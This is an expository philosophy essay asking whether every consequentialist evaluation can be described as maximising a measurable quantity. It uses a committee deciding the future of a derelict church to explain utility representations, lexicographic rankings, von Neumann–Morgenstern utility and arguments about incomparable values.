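# Must a consequentialist evaluation be describable as maximising a measurable quantity?

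## What the claim says and what its words can mean

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories that judge the rightness of an act only by what it brings about. Applying such a theory requires comparing the outcomes of the available acts, and any rule that does this is an evaluation function. It may output numbers, grades, or only verdicts such as "this one is better than that one". An outcome is whatever the rule takes as its input, and philosophers disagree about how much of the act itself, the rejected options and the past it should include.

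People often claim that every consequentialist evaluation, however complicated, maximises something. Some regard this as almost true by definition. Others think it is plainly false because nobody can measure beauty or loyalty, and others accept it but doubt that it is informative. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "maximise" to make at least four different claims.

### Consequentialism without utilitarianism

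The claim looks most natural for classic utilitarianism, on which pleasure is the only good, pain the only bad, and the right act is the one that leaves the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham described how to measure this balance in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure considered by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, Bentham also considered the chance that further pleasure follows, the chance that pain does not follow, and the number of people affected. One then subtracts each person's total pain from their total pleasure and adds up the results for everyone concerned.

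Whether anyone could carry this out is a separate question. Bentham defended the method by comparing it to the way people value land, which depends on the length of the tenure and on how certain and how near possession is. But he conceded that people valuing an estate don't consider the first item on his list, the intensity of the pleasures it will give, because intensity depends on what each owner does with the estate.

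Bentham's theory also combines several claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Consequentialism* separates classic utilitarianism into eleven, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. They include hedonism (only pleasure and pain count), aggregation (the value of the consequences is some function of the values of their parts), and the requirement that consequences be the best, not merely satisfactory. A theorist can drop any of these and still judge acts by consequences alone. The article's example of a theory without hedonism is the absurd view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That number is easy to measure, so measurability evidently does not make an evaluation plausible.

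Some people accept part of the bundle and reject the rest. The blog post *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011) rejects seven of the eleven claims, including hedonism and aggregation, though its writer is still "mostly" a consequentialist. The writer also doubts that their own preferences meet the conditions decision theorists require for assigning utilities to a person.

G. E. Moore rejected hedonism but still wrote of amounts of good. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he held that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods, and that duties are justified by bringing about as much of them as possible. This resembles Bentham's view with other goods in place of pleasure, but Moore also took these goods to be "organic unities", wholes whose value need not equal the sum of the values of their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy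 gives the example of punishment. A world containing a crime and its punishment may be better than one containing the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. Moore can therefore say that one world contains more good than another, but he has no rule for calculating the total from the values of the parts.

He also argued against equating goodness with any quantity like Bentham's. Someone who knows that an act maximises pleasure can still sensibly ask whether it is right, so "right" cannot mean "maximises pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that this "open-question argument" still supports some views in metaethics, while other philosophers dismiss it as crudely fallacious. Even if the argument works, it concerns only what "good" means, so some natural quantity might still happen to rise and fall with goodness.

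Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, went further both in recognising plural goods and in treating their value arithmetically. His tentative list includes happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. He suggested that these goods may carry weights, and that the right act is the one that contributes most to their weighted sum in the long run. He did not work out where the weights come from. To establish what has intrinsic value, he would ask well-informed and experienced people to imagine two lives or worlds that differ in a single respect, and see whether they settle on preferring one. This method produces comparisons, but it does not measure amounts of a good such as solidarity.

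A consequentialist does not have to add up separate goods. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, interprets "maximise the good" as making the world as a whole as good as it can be, and warns against assuming that the goodness of the whole is the total of the goodness of its parts. Two things may each be better than a third on their own but worse than it in combination. On this interpretation, a consequentialist needs only an ordering of whole worlds. Some philosophers think that almost any moral theory, including theories about rights and promises, can be expressed as such an ordering.

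### The committee and the church

A town committee must decide what happens to a derelict church. It can leave the building as a ruin, make it a concert hall, or sell it for flats, and it cares about beauty, memory and money. The sale would bring in two million pounds, the hall would roughly pay for itself, and fencing the ruin would cost a little every year. The hall would be the most beautiful of the three and the flats the least. The ruin ranks first for memory and the hall last, because the hall's foyer would cover the old graveyard, while the developer of the flats has promised to keep it.

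Suppose the committee judges the hall better than the ruin and the ruin better than the flats. It now has a ranking, which is an ordering of outcomes by "at least as good as". Two outcomes are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. One outcome is better than another if it is at least as good as the other but not vice versa.

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair. The committee's ranking would be incomplete if the members found neither the hall nor the ruin better but denied that the two are equally good. The two would then be incomparable. Consequentialists differ over whether to allow this. Brown at first assumes completeness for simplicity. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, allows that options may be good in such different ways that no single scale ranks them, but he still requires agents to maximise expected value. An incomplete ranking does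 not by itself disqualify the committee from being consequentialist.

A ranking is transitive if, whenever one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Even a reasonable-looking rule can fail to produce such a ranking. Suppose the committee decides that one option beats another if it does better on two of the three concerns. The hall beats the ruin on beauty and money, the ruin beats the flats on beauty and memory, and the flats beat the hall on memory and money. The verdicts form a cycle, so no option is best. The rule is still an evaluation function, because it depends only on outcomes and gives a verdict on every pair, though it may not be a sensible one.

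The ranking without the circle puts the hall first, the ruin second and the flats third. A utility function for this ranking is any assignment of real numbers that gives better outcomes higher numbers and equally good outcomes the same number. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to the hall, the ruin and the flats works, and so does assigning 100, 7 and −4. The term "utility" survives from Bentham's day, but the numbers need not stand for pleasure, usefulness or anything felt. Such numbers always exist for a complete, transitive ranking of three outcomes, but they may not exist when the set of outcomes is infinite.

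### Four readings

When somebody claims that the committee maximises something, the claim may be any of these:

- (A) There is a natural quantity, such as pleasure or money, that the committee maximises.
- (B) One can write the committee's ranking as numbers.
- (C) One can find some function that the committee's behaviour maximises.
- (D) The committee has a goal that explains its choices.

To maximise, in the full sense, is to choose from every set of options the one that scores highest on a function fixed in advance. Only A clearly uses the word this way. If the quantity is money, A is false of this committee, because a committee that maximised money would sell. A may well be false for pleasure too. Suppose a survey showed that the flats would produce the most pleasure, since residents would enjoy them daily while most concert-goers come twice a year, and the committee chose the hall anyway.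 A defender of A might reply that the committee maximises its own satisfaction, but that helps only if someone can measure the satisfaction without looking at the vote. A measurable quantity here is one whose amount can be found without first knowing which choice it is meant to explain or justify. The same test applies to a weighted sum like Railton's. If the members fix their weights, and their marks for beauty and memory, before they know which option will win, there is some case for calling the total a quantity that guides them. If they adjust the weights until the hall wins, the total only records a ranking they already had.

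A list of failed candidate quantities cannot conclusively refute A, because some odd quantity might still fit. But it is fair to ask A's defender to name that quantity.

Reading B is true of the ranking that puts the hall first, the ruin second and the flats last, and false of the two-out-of-three rule, so it rules something out, but not much. It leaves open the reasons for the ranking, since a committee that put the flats last out of spite towards the developer would have the same ranking and could use the same numbers. It also leaves open what anyone does. If the treasurer panics about a loan and pushes through the sale, the committee has acted against its ranking, but that ranking can still be written as 3, 2, 1.

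The panicked sale is also consistent with C. By selling, the committee maximised a function that assigns 1 to selling and 0 to everything else, and a similar function can be constructed if the members tossed a coin. Brown mentions an even simpler case, which is that every act maximises the number of integers, because no act changes how many there are. Unless we restrict which functions count or how outcomes may be described, C is true of any behaviour, so we learn nothing about the committee from it.

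For D, the evidence that matters is what the committee would do in different circumstances. Pettit says that an agent with a goal controls for it, meaning that the agent would achieve it fairly reliably across a range of variations on the situation. Suppose the proposed goal is to give the town a beautiful place to gather. Then the committee should lose interest in the hall if tests show that the building would be too damp to use, and should be open to a better site across the road. If it would build the hall regardless, something else explains the choice, perhaps the identity of the architect. This test doesn't require a unit of beauty, and the goal may leave some pairs of options unranked.

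A person can maximise a quantity, even one as plain as money, without that quantity fully explaining his choices. Railton describes a man called Ned, with expensive tastes, a second marriage and children nearing college age, who invests his money and labour in whatever ways he thinks will maximise return. He does this partly to live well and to look after his children, not solely for the sake of the money. An observer who knew only that Ned maximises income would probably be surprised by what he did once the college fees were paid.

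Disputes about maximising tend to go wrong because the parties switch between readings without noticing. Suppose that, after the committee chooses the hall, a councillor tells an economist that it wasn't maximising anything, since there is no unit of beauty. The economist disagrees, because the committee ranked the hall above the ruin and the ruin above the flats, so the options can be numbered 3, 2 and 1. The councillor asks what these are amounts of, and the economist replies that they needn't be amounts of anything. The councillor then asks about the two-out-of-three rule that one member had proposed, which ranks the options in a cycle. The economist replies that whatever the committee had ended up doing under that rule, some function would have had its highest value there.

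The councillor concludes that the claim is empty, and the economist that it is undeniable, but they never disagreed about a fact. The councillor was denying A, while the economist asserted B and switched to C when B ran into a counterexample. The mistake would become serious if the economist went on to advise the committee that, because it is a maximiser, it must have a price at which it would trade the graveyard for cash. Establishing that would take an argument about the committee's actual values, not just the numbers 3, 2 and 1.

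### Criterion and procedure

Another objection to the claim is that no member of the committee ever did a sum. Consequentialists usually reply that a criterion of right action differs from a procedure for deciding. A criterion fixes what makes an act right, whether or not anybody can apply it beforehand, while a procedure is a method that people actually follow. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculation before every moral judgment. Moore, in the chapter of *Principia Ethica* called *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, held that showing an act to be a duty would require knowing all its effects throughout an infinite future, the value of those effects, and the same for every alternative. Nobody could decide about a church that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case to golf, where physical laws govern the ball's flight but players do not calculate forces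 when planning their shots.

Railton's names for this distinction are the usual ones. Under subjective consequentialism, people should try to work out which act would do most good and then do it. Under objective consequentialism, the right act is the one that would in fact do most good, however the agent arrives at it. The two can conflict. Someone who must always calculate must first decide how long to spend calculating, and before that how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Railton proposes developing habits of giving more or less time to different kinds of decision, because such habits do more good than endless deliberation. A person who judges acts by a maximising criterion may therefore have good reason not to calculate.

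The committee might decide without using numbers, by walking round the site and voting or by following a heritage rule, and its members' ranking could still be complete and transitive. Or it might give the options marks out of ten, find that the totals favour the flats, and vote for the hall anyway, in which case the marks would not represent the committee's ranking.

A criterion also need not explain anything. Brown treats consequentialism as the thesis that the right acts are always the acts with the best outcomes, without claiming that they are right *because* their outcomes are best. Reading D does involve explanation, but it does not require anyone to have the goal in mind when choosing. Railton's example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a professional's advice, he learns to become absorbed in the play itself, and he plays better. If he hadn't improved,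 he would have dropped the experiment, so the goal of winning still governs what he does even though he has trained himself not to think about it during play. Similarly, the committee might spend an evening discussing roof timbers without mentioning a place for the town to gather, and providing one could still be the goal that explains its vote.

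## When a ranking can be written as a number

On Reading B, the committee's ranking can be written as numbers. This is a mathematical claim, and mathematicians know exactly when it is true. It depends on how many outcomes there are and on the pattern of comparisons among them. The reasons for the comparisons do not matter, so the same conditions apply whether the committee is ranking by beauty, loyalty or money.

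### Counting what each outcome beats

With finitely many outcomes, one can score each by the number of others it beats. The hall beats two, the ruin one and the flats none, so they score 2, 1 and 0. This works for any complete, transitive ranking. A better outcome beats the worse one and, by transitivity, everything the worse one beats, so its score is at least one higher. Two equally good outcomes beat the same others, so they get the same score.

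The method fails without those two conditions. Under the two-out-of-three rule, each option beats exactly one other, so all three score 1, as if they were equally good. No other numbers would work, because the hall's number would have to exceed the ruin's, the ruin's exceed the flats', and the flats' exceed the hall's. When two outcomes are incomparable, neither is better and they are not equally good. Real numbers cannot represent this, because two real numbers are either equal or one is greater.

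Counting also fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the committee wants a new spire, prefers taller ones, and may choose any height up to forty metres that can be written as a fraction. Every height above zero then ranks above infinitely many others. But one can still list the fractions as first, second, third and so on, so that each one eventually appears. A set is countable if it is finite or can be listed in this way.

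For a countable set, we can give the first outcome on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and the nth 1/2ⁿ. An outcome's score is the total weight of all the outcomes worse than it. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score is finite. The earlier argument still applies, because a better outcome's score includes all the weight in a worse one's score, plus the weight of the worse outcome itself. In his lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean reaches the same result without a sum. He takes the outcomes in their listed order and gives each a number that fits its rank among those already numbered. A suitable number always exists, because there is another real number between any two.

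The scores depend on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with value. With the hall listed first, the ruin second and the flats third, the flats score 0, the ruin 1/8 and the hall 3/8. Reversing the list changes these scores to 0, 1/2 and 3/4. The hall's lead over the ruin is bigger than the ruin's lead over the flats in the first case, and smaller in the second. The committee's opinions are the same in both cases, so the sizes of these gaps give no information about those opinions.

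### Complicated values

The countable construction is a fairly strong reply to people who say their values are too intricate for a utility function. Suppose the outcomes are all those that someone could describe in a finite text. We can list the texts, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so there are only countably many. If an evaluation compares these outcomes completely and transitively, it has a numerical representation, even if it takes a thousand pages to explain why one outcome is better than another. Intricacy would prevent this only if it produced cycles or incomparable pairs.

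Rankings that involve Moore's organic wholes can also be written as numbers. Suppose four possible worlds differ only in whether someone commits a crime and whether someone is punished. A retributivist might rank them, from best to worst: no crime and no punishment, a crime with its punishment, a crime without punishment, and the punishment of an innocent person. Counting the worlds ranked below each one gives scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Adding punishment raises the score by 1 if there has been a crime and lowers it by 3 if there hasn't, so no single number can represent the value of punishment as such. Moore's view rules out scoring a world by adding up fixed values for its parts, but still allows numbers to be assigned to whole worlds.

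The numbers can still be hard to find. In the thousand-page case, working out an outcome's score would require knowing how it compares with every other outcome on the list.

### Continuous goods

Some goods seem to vary continuously, as length, time and area do. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can list all the real numbers, even those between 0 and 1, so a set of outcomes that includes every possible length is uncountable. Completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee a numerical representation for such a set.

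The ranking also needs a countable set of outcomes that serve as markers. Whenever one outcome is better than another, some marker must lie between them in the ranking or tie with one of them. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls this condition Debreu separability, after the economist Gerard Debreu, and states his theorem that a complete, transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it meets the condition. If ties were not allowed, the condition would wrongly exclude the whole numbers, which have a numerical representation even though no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

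Markers are enough because we can use them to score the outcomes. We list the markers and give the nth a weight of 1/2ⁿ, as before. We then add a marker's weight to an outcome's score once if the marker ties with the outcome, and twice if the marker is worse. No marker adds more to a worse outcome's score than to a better one's, and the marker between the two adds strictly more to the better one's. Conversely, any ranking that one can copy into the real numbers has countably many markers, because the real numbers do, namely the fractions. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, notes that the modern proof rests on a theorem of Cantor's about ordered sets.

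Checking for markers directly can be awkward, and economists more often rely on a result that Debreu published in 1954. A ranking is continuous if, whenever one outcome is better than another, anything sufficiently like the first is better than anything sufficiently like the second. Debreu's theorem says that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a continuous utility function, meaning that the number never jumps when the outcome changes gradually, provided the space of outcomes is not too large. The version in *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) requires the space to be "second countable", which is true of any space whose points can be described by finitely many real numbers.

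Dean gives a simplified proof that a utility function exists when outcomes are bundles of finitely many continuous goods. He starts with the bundles whose amounts are all fractions. These are countable, so they already have numbers that represent their ranking. For every bundle, he then takes all the fractional bundles that are no better than it, and gives it the smallest number that none of theirs exceeds. If one bundle is better than another, continuity guarantees that at least two fractional bundles of different value lie between them, so the better bundle gets a higher number.

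Continuity is sufficient for a ranking to be written as a number, but not necessary. Suppose the committee wants a low ceiling to save on heating, but regards any ceiling under eight metres as a failure, worse than any ceiling of eight metres or more. A five-metre ceiling is better than one of 7.99 metres but worse than one of exactly eight, so the ranking is not continuous. It can still be represented by minus the height in metres, plus 100 if the height is at least eight.

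### A ranking with no numbers

Now suppose the committee prefers whichever plan leaves more of the old graveyard undisturbed, and considers money only to break ties. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and, when those match, by their second. It is complete and transitive, and anyone with a map and a price list could apply it.

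If both area and money vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers represents this ranking. The standard proof, which Dean sets out, is short:

1. Suppose there were a utility function. For each possible area, consider two plans that preserve exactly that area, one bringing in one million pounds and the other two million. The second plan is better, so its number is higher, and there is an interval of real numbers between the two.
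2. Take a larger area. Even the one-million plan with the larger area is better than the two-million plan with the smaller area. So the whole interval for the larger area lies above the whole interval for the smaller one, and the two do not overlap.
3. Every interval of real numbers contains a fraction. Since the intervals do not overlap, different areas get different fractions.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as possible areas. But one can list the fractions, and one cannot list the areas. This is a contradiction, so there is no such utility function.

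In terms of markers, every area would need one of its own to separate the two plans, and a countable supply is too small.

*Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, a note for finance researchers, criticises Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are sufficient for a utility function to exist when outcomes are bundles of continuous goods. It adds that a utility function can fail to exist even with a single continuous good.

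In practice, nobody measures land to infinitely many decimal places, and with a fixed limit on precision the ranking can be written as a number. Suppose the committee counts only whole square metres and no plan brings in as much as £10 million. Then the area in square metres, plus the money divided by £10 million, represents the ranking, because the money term is always less than 1 and can only break ties. If the committee measures to the nearest square centimetre but still expresses the area in square metres, it must divide the money by £100 billion. Each finer measurement requires a smaller weight on money, and no weight above zero is small enough for every level of precision.

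A real committee can always avoid the difficulty by rounding. I don't think this makes the general claim true, because that claim covers every consequentialist evaluation, and a theorist may rank outcomes more finely than a surveyor can measure them. The graveyard rule depends only on outcomes, and both of its inputs are quantities people know how to measure, but it does not maximise any real-valued function.

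### Would other kinds of number do?

One response is to drop the requirement that utility be a single real number. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) treated utility as a vector, a list of real numbers compared in dictionary order. For the graveyard rule, the vector is the area followed by the money. Chipman made no assumptions about what the alternatives are, so his result is very general, though the lists can be long. According to *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, even a countably infinite list is too short for some rankings.

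Another option is to use a number system with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Abraham Robinson made such systems rigorous in the 1960s. One can score each plan by its area plus an infinitesimal times its money, so that no sum of money outweighs even the smallest difference in area. Mathematicians call these systems non-Archimedean because adding a smaller positive amount to itself repeatedly may never exceed a larger one.

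Whether such a score is a quantity is partly a matter of definition. One reason to call it a quantity is that the scores are ordered, and "choose the highest" is a clear instruction. But measuring something with a unit means finding how many copies of the unit match it, and no number of copies of an infinitesimal unit will match a square metre. The ranking also doesn't single out one infinitesimal, since one ten times as large would represent it equally well. And if vectors of any length are allowed, every complete, transitive ranking can be represented, so saying that a ranking has a representation adds nothing to saying that it is complete and transitive. It seems more accurate to describe the graveyard rule as maximising two quantities in order of priority. That may be enough for the claim that the committee maximises *something*, but not for the claim that it maximises a single measurable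 quantity.

### Ordinal numbers and lotteries

If real numbers represent a ranking, any other numbers in the same order represent it equally well. A scale on which only the order is meaningful is called an ordinal scale. If the hall is assigned 3 and the flats 1, it does not follow that the hall is three times as good as the flats. Nor does it follow from the numbers 3, 2 and 1 that the steps between the options are equal.

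This becomes a practical problem when the committee is unsure what its acts will lead to. Suppose it can either keep the ruin or apply for permission to build the hall. The application has a one-half chance of success, and if it fails the committee must sell to the developer. With the scores 3, 2 and 1, applying averages 2, the same as keeping the ruin. With 100, 7 and −4, which represent the same ranking, applying averages 48 and keeping the ruin scores only 7. The ranking of the three outcomes therefore does not determine whether the committee should apply.

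John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, how to get more informative numbers by asking for more comparisons. Their method uses rankings of lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, as well as rankings of sure outcomes. The expected utility of an act, in the definition from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the act multiplied by its utility. In a common modern statement, the theorem has these conditions:

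- The ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second (continuity).
- If one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery (independence).

If a ranking of lotteries meets these conditions, there is a utility function on which the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. Whether a reasonable person's ranking must meet them is a separate dispute.

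We can find the committee's numbers by setting the flats at 0 and the hall at 1, then asking how likely the application must be to succeed for the committee to find it exactly as good as keeping the ruin for certain. If the answer is 70 per cent, the application's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the ruin's utility must also be 0.7. This number constrains choices the committee hasn't yet considered. Suppose one plan preserves the ruin with probability 0.8, another delivers the hall with probability 0.6, and both otherwise lead to the flats. The first has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second has 0.6, so a committee that meets the conditions must prefer the second.

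The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If the committee had set the flats at 20 and the hall at 120, the ruin would have come out at 90. In both cases the difference between the flats and the ruin is seven-thirds of the difference between the ruin and the hall. Any two sets of von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers for the same ranking have the same ratios of differences, and differ only in their zero point and unit. This is an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. On such a scale, "the hall is twice as good" has no meaning, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°).

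The continuity condition rules out strict priorities, even when there are only three outcomes. Suppose the committee's first choice is to keep the graveyard and gain two million pounds, its second is to keep it and gain one million, and its last is to lose it. If keeping the graveyard has strict priority, any lottery with a chance of losing it is worse than keeping it for certain and gaining one million, so no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. The three outcomes can be numbered 3, 2 and 1, but the ranking of *lotteries* over them has no real-valued representation. The earlier proof applies here with the probability of losing the graveyard in place of area, and the probability of gaining two million breaks ties.

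### The dispute over "measurable utility"

Economists argued for decades over whether utility is measurable, often meaning different things by "measurable". On the usual account, the economists who made utility central to their subject in the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras, treated it as cardinal, so that the size of differences mattered. Vilfredo Pareto and later John Hicks then showed that economics could manage with order alone. Moscati, in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, disputes that these three treated utility as cardinal. For them, as for the other sciences of their time, measuring a thing meant finding its numerical ratio to a unit, which requires more than an interval scale. Moscati argues that they kept this idea of measurement even though it did not fit what they did in their economics.

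According to Moscati's *Measuring Utility*, the idea of an interval scale of utility became established only between 1910 and 1945. In the same period, physicists, philosophers and psychologists were developing a broader, "representational" view, in which measuring things means assigning them numbers whose relations mirror the relations among the things. Economists adopted this view in the 1950s, while debating what von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility numbers represented. Those numbers had made utility look measurable again, and many readers wondered whether they measured satisfaction, which Pareto and Hicks had taught them to do without.

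In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that Jevons and Alfred Marshall had used a utility index to analyse choices between sure outcomes, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from choices between risky options. These are different concepts, though both are called utility.

Suppose the committee's treasurer says, with no mention of risk, that going from the flats to the ruin would be exactly as great an improvement as going from the ruin to the hall. That puts the ruin at 0.5. When asked about the planning application, though, she would give up the ruin only for at least a 70 per cent chance of success, which puts the ruin at 0.7. Her two answers are consistent. She may dislike taking chances with the town's property, in which case the second number reflects her caution as well as the strength of her preferences. Both indices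 put the options in the same order but give different gaps between them.

Ellsberg's distinction did not end the confusion. A 1989 article, *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, cited continuing misleading statements about the theory as one reason to revisit the original text. Some writers reject cardinal utility altogether. The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* holds that psychological magnitudes cannot be measured because there is no "objectively extensive unit" for them, and that a choice shows only that someone prefers one thing to another. But measurement does not require such a unit, since people measured temperature long before they had a unit of it that they could lay end to end. And although a single choice shows only a preference, a pattern of choices among lotteries can fix the ratios between gaps in utility, provided the conditions of the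 theorem hold. The sceptics have a stronger case when they deny that these ratios measure amounts of feeling. Friedman defends cardinal utility in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, though he describes the general question of which approach is better as still open.

### What the numbers are good for

A numerical representation is mainly a convenience. It replaces a long table of comparisons with one function that people can analyse using algebra and calculus. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are more useful, since a few judgements about lotteries determine a great many others. Neither kind of representation guarantees that there is a best option. If the developer would pay any sum below two million pounds but not two million itself, the committee could always do better than any price the developer would accept by asking for slightly more, so no price is best.

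The test for a measurable quantity was whether one can find its amount without first knowing the choice it is meant to explain or justify. Scores from the counting method fail this test. The hall scores 2 because the committee prefers it to both the ruin and the flats, so one has to know those preferences before working out the score. Saying that the committee chose the hall because it had the highest score would therefore be circular.

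Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come closer to being a measurable quantity. The committee's answer about the planning application gave the ruin a utility of 0.7, and that number then settled a comparison between two other plans that nobody had asked about. In 1948–49, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tried this approach with real people, using the bets their subjects would accept to measure what money was worth to them. They concluded that their results supported the view that utility can be measured. If the utilities derived from someone's earlier bets predict later ones, they have at least been tested against choices other than those used to derive them.

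But such an experiment measures a person's preferences among risky options, not something in the outcomes that makes one of them better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which it is legitimate to calculate expectations. The committee cannot explain to a resident why the hall is better than the ruin by saying that the hall has a utility of 1 and the ruin 0.7, because it arrived at those figures by consulting its own preferences. To explain this with a number, the committee would need a quantity that the resident could check without asking what the committee prefers, and a reason to think that more of it is better.

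## Values that have no common unit

People call values such as beauty and memory intangible for at least three reasons. These values may be hard to observe, they may have no unit in common with other values, or they may make some outcomes incomparable. With finitely many outcomes, only incomparability, of these three, prevents a numerical representation. Calling a value intangible is therefore not enough to show that no quantity could represent an evaluation that includes it.

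### Three senses of "intangible"

People's attachment to the church is hard to observe. Many of those who married there have moved away, and those who stayed may not know how much they would miss the graveyard until it is gone. This makes it hard to find out which plan preserves the most attachment, but it doesn't make the ranking incomplete. One plan can preserve more attachment than another even if nobody can tell, and a committee that has only guesses can rank the plans by those.

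Beauty and money have no common unit. Nobody can say how many pounds a well-proportioned nave is worth, and the committee never tried to. It still ranked all three plans, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent its ranking. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace philosophers' interest in comparability problems back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the side and diagonal of a square are not in a ratio of whole numbers. This means that no unit, however small, fits exactly into both, yet the two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer by a factor of the square root of two.

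A ranking can be complete even if it never allows one value to be traded for another. The philosopher James Griffin counted "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, as a kind of incommensurability. The graveyard rule works this way, yet it compares every pair of plans.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in more than one sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some authors apply it when one thing is better than another but nobody can say by how much. Others, including Joseph Raz, reserve it for incomparability. Because of this ambiguity, it is easy to show that two values have no common unit and then conclude, without further argument, that outcomes involving them are incomparable.

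Outcomes can be comparable even when the values they serve have no common unit. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, although one works in sound and the other in stone. Similarly, a splendid concert hall is better than a ruin whose gravestones have been stolen, even though the two serve different values. Showing that two outcomes are incomparable therefore requires an argument about that particular pair.

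### The small-improvement argument

The most influential argument of this kind is the small-improvement argument. Chang credits it to Ronald de Sousa, who published it in 1974, and names Raz among those who took it up. Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

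Suppose an election brings in a new committee, which discusses the church for months and finds neither the hall nor the ruin better. A donor then offers £500 for more comfortable chairs in the hall. The argument runs:

1. Neither the hall nor the ruin is better than the other.
2. The hall with the new chairs is better than the hall without them.
3. The hall with the new chairs is not better than the ruin.
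4. If the hall and the ruin were equally good, anything better than the hall would also be better than the ruin. By 2 and 3 this is not so, so they are not equally good.

It follows from 1 and 4 that the hall and the ruin are incomparable. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Critics usually reject 1 or 3, on the grounds that the committee may not be able to tell which plan is better. The true ranking might be complete, and the chairs might determine which plan is better without the committee noticing.

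Chang replies first with a case that ignorance seems unlikely to explain. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her. A critic can accept this but deny that anyone has similar authority over careers or churches, so Chang adds a second case. An appointments committee has read everything two philosophers have written and judges that neither has shown more talent. She says the committee members have positive evidence for that judgement, and don't merely lack evidence that one candidate is ahead.

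This seems less decisive than the case of the tea. Careful people can agree and still be wrong, and it is easy to mistake agreement that neither candidate is clearly better for agreement that neither is better. But Chang also has a version that does not depend on any single verdict. In this version, the hall can have an endowment or a debt of any size. With a huge endowment it is better than the ruin, and with a crippling debt it is worse. The argument assumes that a change of one pound can never take the hall from worse than the ruin to better than it. If we move from the debt to the endowment a pound at a time, the first hall that is not worse than the ruin therefore cannot be better than it. Nor can it be equally good, because then adding 50p would make it better than the ruin and removing 50p would make it worse, and those two halls differ by only one pound. So this hall and the ruin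 are incomparable.

A defender of complete rankings has to say that some exact pound changes the ranking. That is possible, and it is true for someone who actually ranks by a weighted sum. But it is a substantial claim about the committee's values, and the complexity of those values is no reason to believe it.

Raz also argued for incomparability from the commitment that some relationships require. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month, and Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He did not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. The committee might regard the graveyard in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incomparability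 depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also covers fewer cases than the small-improvement argument, since people can compare coffee with tea and still enjoy both.

### Parity and vagueness

Some philosophers accept that the hall and the ruin cannot be ranked but think they can still be compared. Chang thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She uses "incomparable" more narrowly than Raz, only for two things with no positive relation between them, so she counts things on a par as comparable.

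Chang's argument for parity uses a chain of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is better. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor further up the chain, including Michelangelo. By assumption, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, so some fourth relation must hold between them.

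Chang allows one exception to the claim about small changes. Suppose your well-being and mine cannot be weighed against each other, and one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If you have 10 and I have 9 in the first state, and you have 9 and I have 10 in the second, the two states are incomparable. Raising your 9 to 10 makes the second state better than the first. Here a small change in one respect does make incomparable states comparable, because the comparison comes from a rule and involves no balancing. The argument for parity therefore applies only where people can balance one consideration against another, and whether they can do so with beauty and memory is part of the dispute.

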